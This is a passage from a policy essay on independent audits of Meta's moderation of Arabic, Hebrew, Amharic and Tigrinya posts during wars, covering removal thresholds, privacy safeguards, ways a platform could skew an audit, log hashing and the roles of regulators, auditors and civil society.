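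The Oversight Board had said it would count the recommendation as implemented only once Meta published the results, so by that test the recommendation is not complete. The Board welcomed Meta's other commitments and hoped the company would become more open about how it assesses accuracy. Meta still lists the Board's earlier request for error rates by country and language as in progress, which is hard to reconcile with its refusal to publish the results. A table of those rates for each rule would largely satisfy both requests.

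The Board also asked Meta to explain how it sets the thresholds for leaving a post alone, sending it to a reviewer or removing it. Meta said its website already covered this, and marked the recommendation for full implementation. In its reply, Meta said it orders posts for human review by how serious they are, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. That does not explain why a post needs a score of 80% in one place and 25% in another. SMEX, a digital rights group that works in the Arab world, criticised the response for leaving the thresholds unclear.

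### Objections to outside access

Platforms' main objection is privacy. They have argued that their data are highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly, although Bruns notes that they also sell data to paying customers. The concern is still legitimate for removed posts, because removing the author's name may not hide who wrote them. Followers may recognise the wording or the photograph, and a post that Meta removed from Facebook may still be on another site.

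A secure data room greatly reduces this risk. Reviewers read the posts on a locked system that records what they open, and they leave with only labels and totals. The auditor can withhold figures based on very few accounts, such as fewer than ten. Reviewers could still memorise a post, so the auditor should also be able to exclude and penalise anyone who breaks confidentiality.

Disclosure might also help people evade moderation. This is a strong reason to keep blocklists secret, since people who know the banned words can disguise them. It is a weaker reason to hide thresholds, because users don't see the scores of their own posts. It is weaker still for error rates, because knowing that 8% of innocent posts in a dialect were removed would not tell anyone how to write a threat that gets through. A platform could give thresholds to the auditor immediately and publish them after three months.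 If the emergency continued, a regulator could extend the delay, as long as it set a new date.

In a war zone, a leak could get people killed. Armed groups and intelligence agencies would be interested in a file of accounts that software had flagged for supporting terrorism, even if many of the flags were wrong. Governments might also pressure auditors or their relatives. The auditor should therefore keep the data in a country outside the conflict, replace exact locations with large areas, and hold only the sampled posts. These precautions make some questions harder to answer. An auditor who removes all location data could not find a threshold that applied only in the Palestinian territories, so the platform should at least record which setting it used for each post.

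The last objection is that auditors may take sides. CyberWell and 7amleh both know Arabic moderation well, but each was founded to address one kind of harm, and people on the other side would have good reason to doubt an audit that either ran alone. Both could nominate qualified reviewers for a mixed panel, but neither should choose the posts to audit. The same concern applies to Meta, which has a larger stake in the result than any advocacy group.

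### How a company could pass an audit without being fair

The easiest way to influence an audit is to choose what goes into it. Suppose a platform wrongly removed 6,000 of 20,000 Arabic posts in a month:

| Tool | Removals | Wrongful removals | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 12,000 | 1,200 | 10% |
| Image bank and blocklist | 8,000 | 4,800 | 60% |
| Total | 20,000 | 6,000 | 30% |

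If the platform persuades the auditor to examine only "AI decisions", it can supply a random sample of classifier removals and truthfully report an error rate of 10%, even though the audit leaves out four of every five legitimate posts that users lost.

A badly chosen sample can also mislead by accident. To help improve its software, Meta sends reviewers posts that the software handles poorly. A sample from the review queue would therefore probably make the software look worse than it is.

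A company could also change its settings for the audit. It might hide 6% of innocent comments for most of a war, using a threshold of 25%, then raise the threshold to 80% for the week of the audit and hide only 2%. Or it could make appeals more difficult. If users get 1,000 of the 6,000 mistakes reversed, the overturn rate is 5%. If they get only 500 reversed because appeals are harder, the rate falls to 2.5%, although the platform has made just as many mistakes.

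Auditors can make all of this much harder by controlling the random selection of posts for review. At the end of each day, the platform sends the regulator a hash of its log, which is a short code calculated from the whole file. If anyone later changes an entry, the code no longer matches. The auditor waits until the hash arrives before picking the random number that determines which posts to review, so the platform cannot correct those posts beforehand.

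A hash does not reveal what the platform left out of the log. To check for omissions, the auditor can look up removals that users have documented independently, such as the 7amleh cases with full screenshots. If a platform had left a random 10% of its removals out of the log, the chance of finding all 50 of 50 documented removals in it would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The check is weaker if the platform mainly leaves out removals that nobody complained about.

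The platform also has to keep the posts. Under Meta's one-year limit, posts removed at the start of an annual audit period could be gone before the auditor draws a sample. The DSA requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years, but this requirement does not clearly cover every removed post. The Commission can order a platform to keep the documents needed to monitor compliance, and could do so as soon as a war begins.

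Every threshold change needs a dated entry with the old and new values, the rule, language and territory it covers, the reason, the person who approved it and the date it ends. The platform should also save the scores, so that an auditor can test other thresholds and detect a setting that changed just before an audit. Similar entries for classifiers, language models and their instructions would let the auditor check whether the company used the same system it tested.

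### A workable division of roles

No single verifier in the first table has access, independence and the trust of both sides. The work can be divided so that each does the part they are best placed to do:

| Who | Role |
|---|---|
| Platform | Keep the logs, posts, scores and records of changes |
| Regulator | Appoint the auditor, enforce access and review redactions |
| Auditor | Draw the sample, run the review panels and publish the error rates |
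| Vetted researchers | Recalculate the results and test other methods |
| Civil society groups | Nominate reviewers and supply documented cases to check the logs |
| Oversight Board | Judge whether the platform's rules respect human rights |
| Courts | Enforce legal duties and hear claims from users |

The platform should pay for the audit but should not hire the auditor, because an auditor who reported bad results would risk losing a client. Under the DSA, the largest platforms already pay an annual fee for their own supervision, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income. A regulator could fund audits in a similar way.

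In a new conflict, the platform would notify the regulator within a day of changing any threshold for a territory. The auditor would start drawing weekly samples immediately and publish the first error rates after about three months, covering every language and major dialect in the conflict, including those that are not official EU languages. The regulator would need the power to fine a platform that withheld data. The Commission already has a similar power and can fine platforms up to 1% of annual income or turnover for misleading answers and up to 6% for breaking the DSA.

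EU law does not yet require such an audit for posts from Gaza or Ethiopia, but Meta could agree to one by contract. It would pay the full cost in advance into a fund from which it could not withdraw money, let the Oversight Board choose the auditor, and guarantee that the counts would be published. This would be weaker than a legal duty, because Meta could refuse to renew the contract, but it would correct the main weaknesses of the BSR review.

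### The case against this plan

The work would be expensive. If three people each spent three minutes on every post in a sample of 3,000, the sample would take 450 hours for a single language. Weekly samples for three months would take 5,850 hours, not counting any special review of dialects or legal questions. Meta could easily afford this, but a small platform could not, and there may not be enough trained Tigrinya reviewers however much a platform paid. Auditors could use smaller samples in quieter weeks, though this would widen the confidence intervals.

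An easier first step would be for Meta to add Arabic, Hebrew, Amharic and Russian to its existing table of overturn rates. Meta probably has the necessary records and wouldn't need a new institution. It should do this, but the overturn rate depends so heavily on appeals that a badly moderated language could look well moderated.

Regulators also have their own interests. The Commission can fine a platform for doing too little about illegal content, which gives the company a reason to remove more. If the same officials chose the auditor of wrongful removals, they might be reluctant to publicise mistakes that their pressure had encouraged. European governments have also taken positions on the war in Gaza, so Palestinians and Israelis may not see an EU appointee as neutral. A separate appointments panel with members from outside Europe would reduce this problem, although governments would probably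 argue over its membership.

Detailed audits could also discourage companies from measuring their errors. A platform that calculates a high error rate for Palestinian Arabic creates evidence that critics and courts can use against it, and it can avoid doing so by never measuring the dialects separately. Companies should therefore have to preserve the data and let an auditor calculate the rates, regardless of what they measure themselves.

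The plan's most serious weakness is that it depends on Meta's consent outside the EU. Meta accepted the Board's request for a review of Arabic and Hebrew, but never published the review the Board requested for Ethiopia. A voluntary system could easily repeat that pattern, producing audits for conflicts that attract international attention but none for languages such as Amharic and Tigrinya, where the public knows least about what moderation misses.
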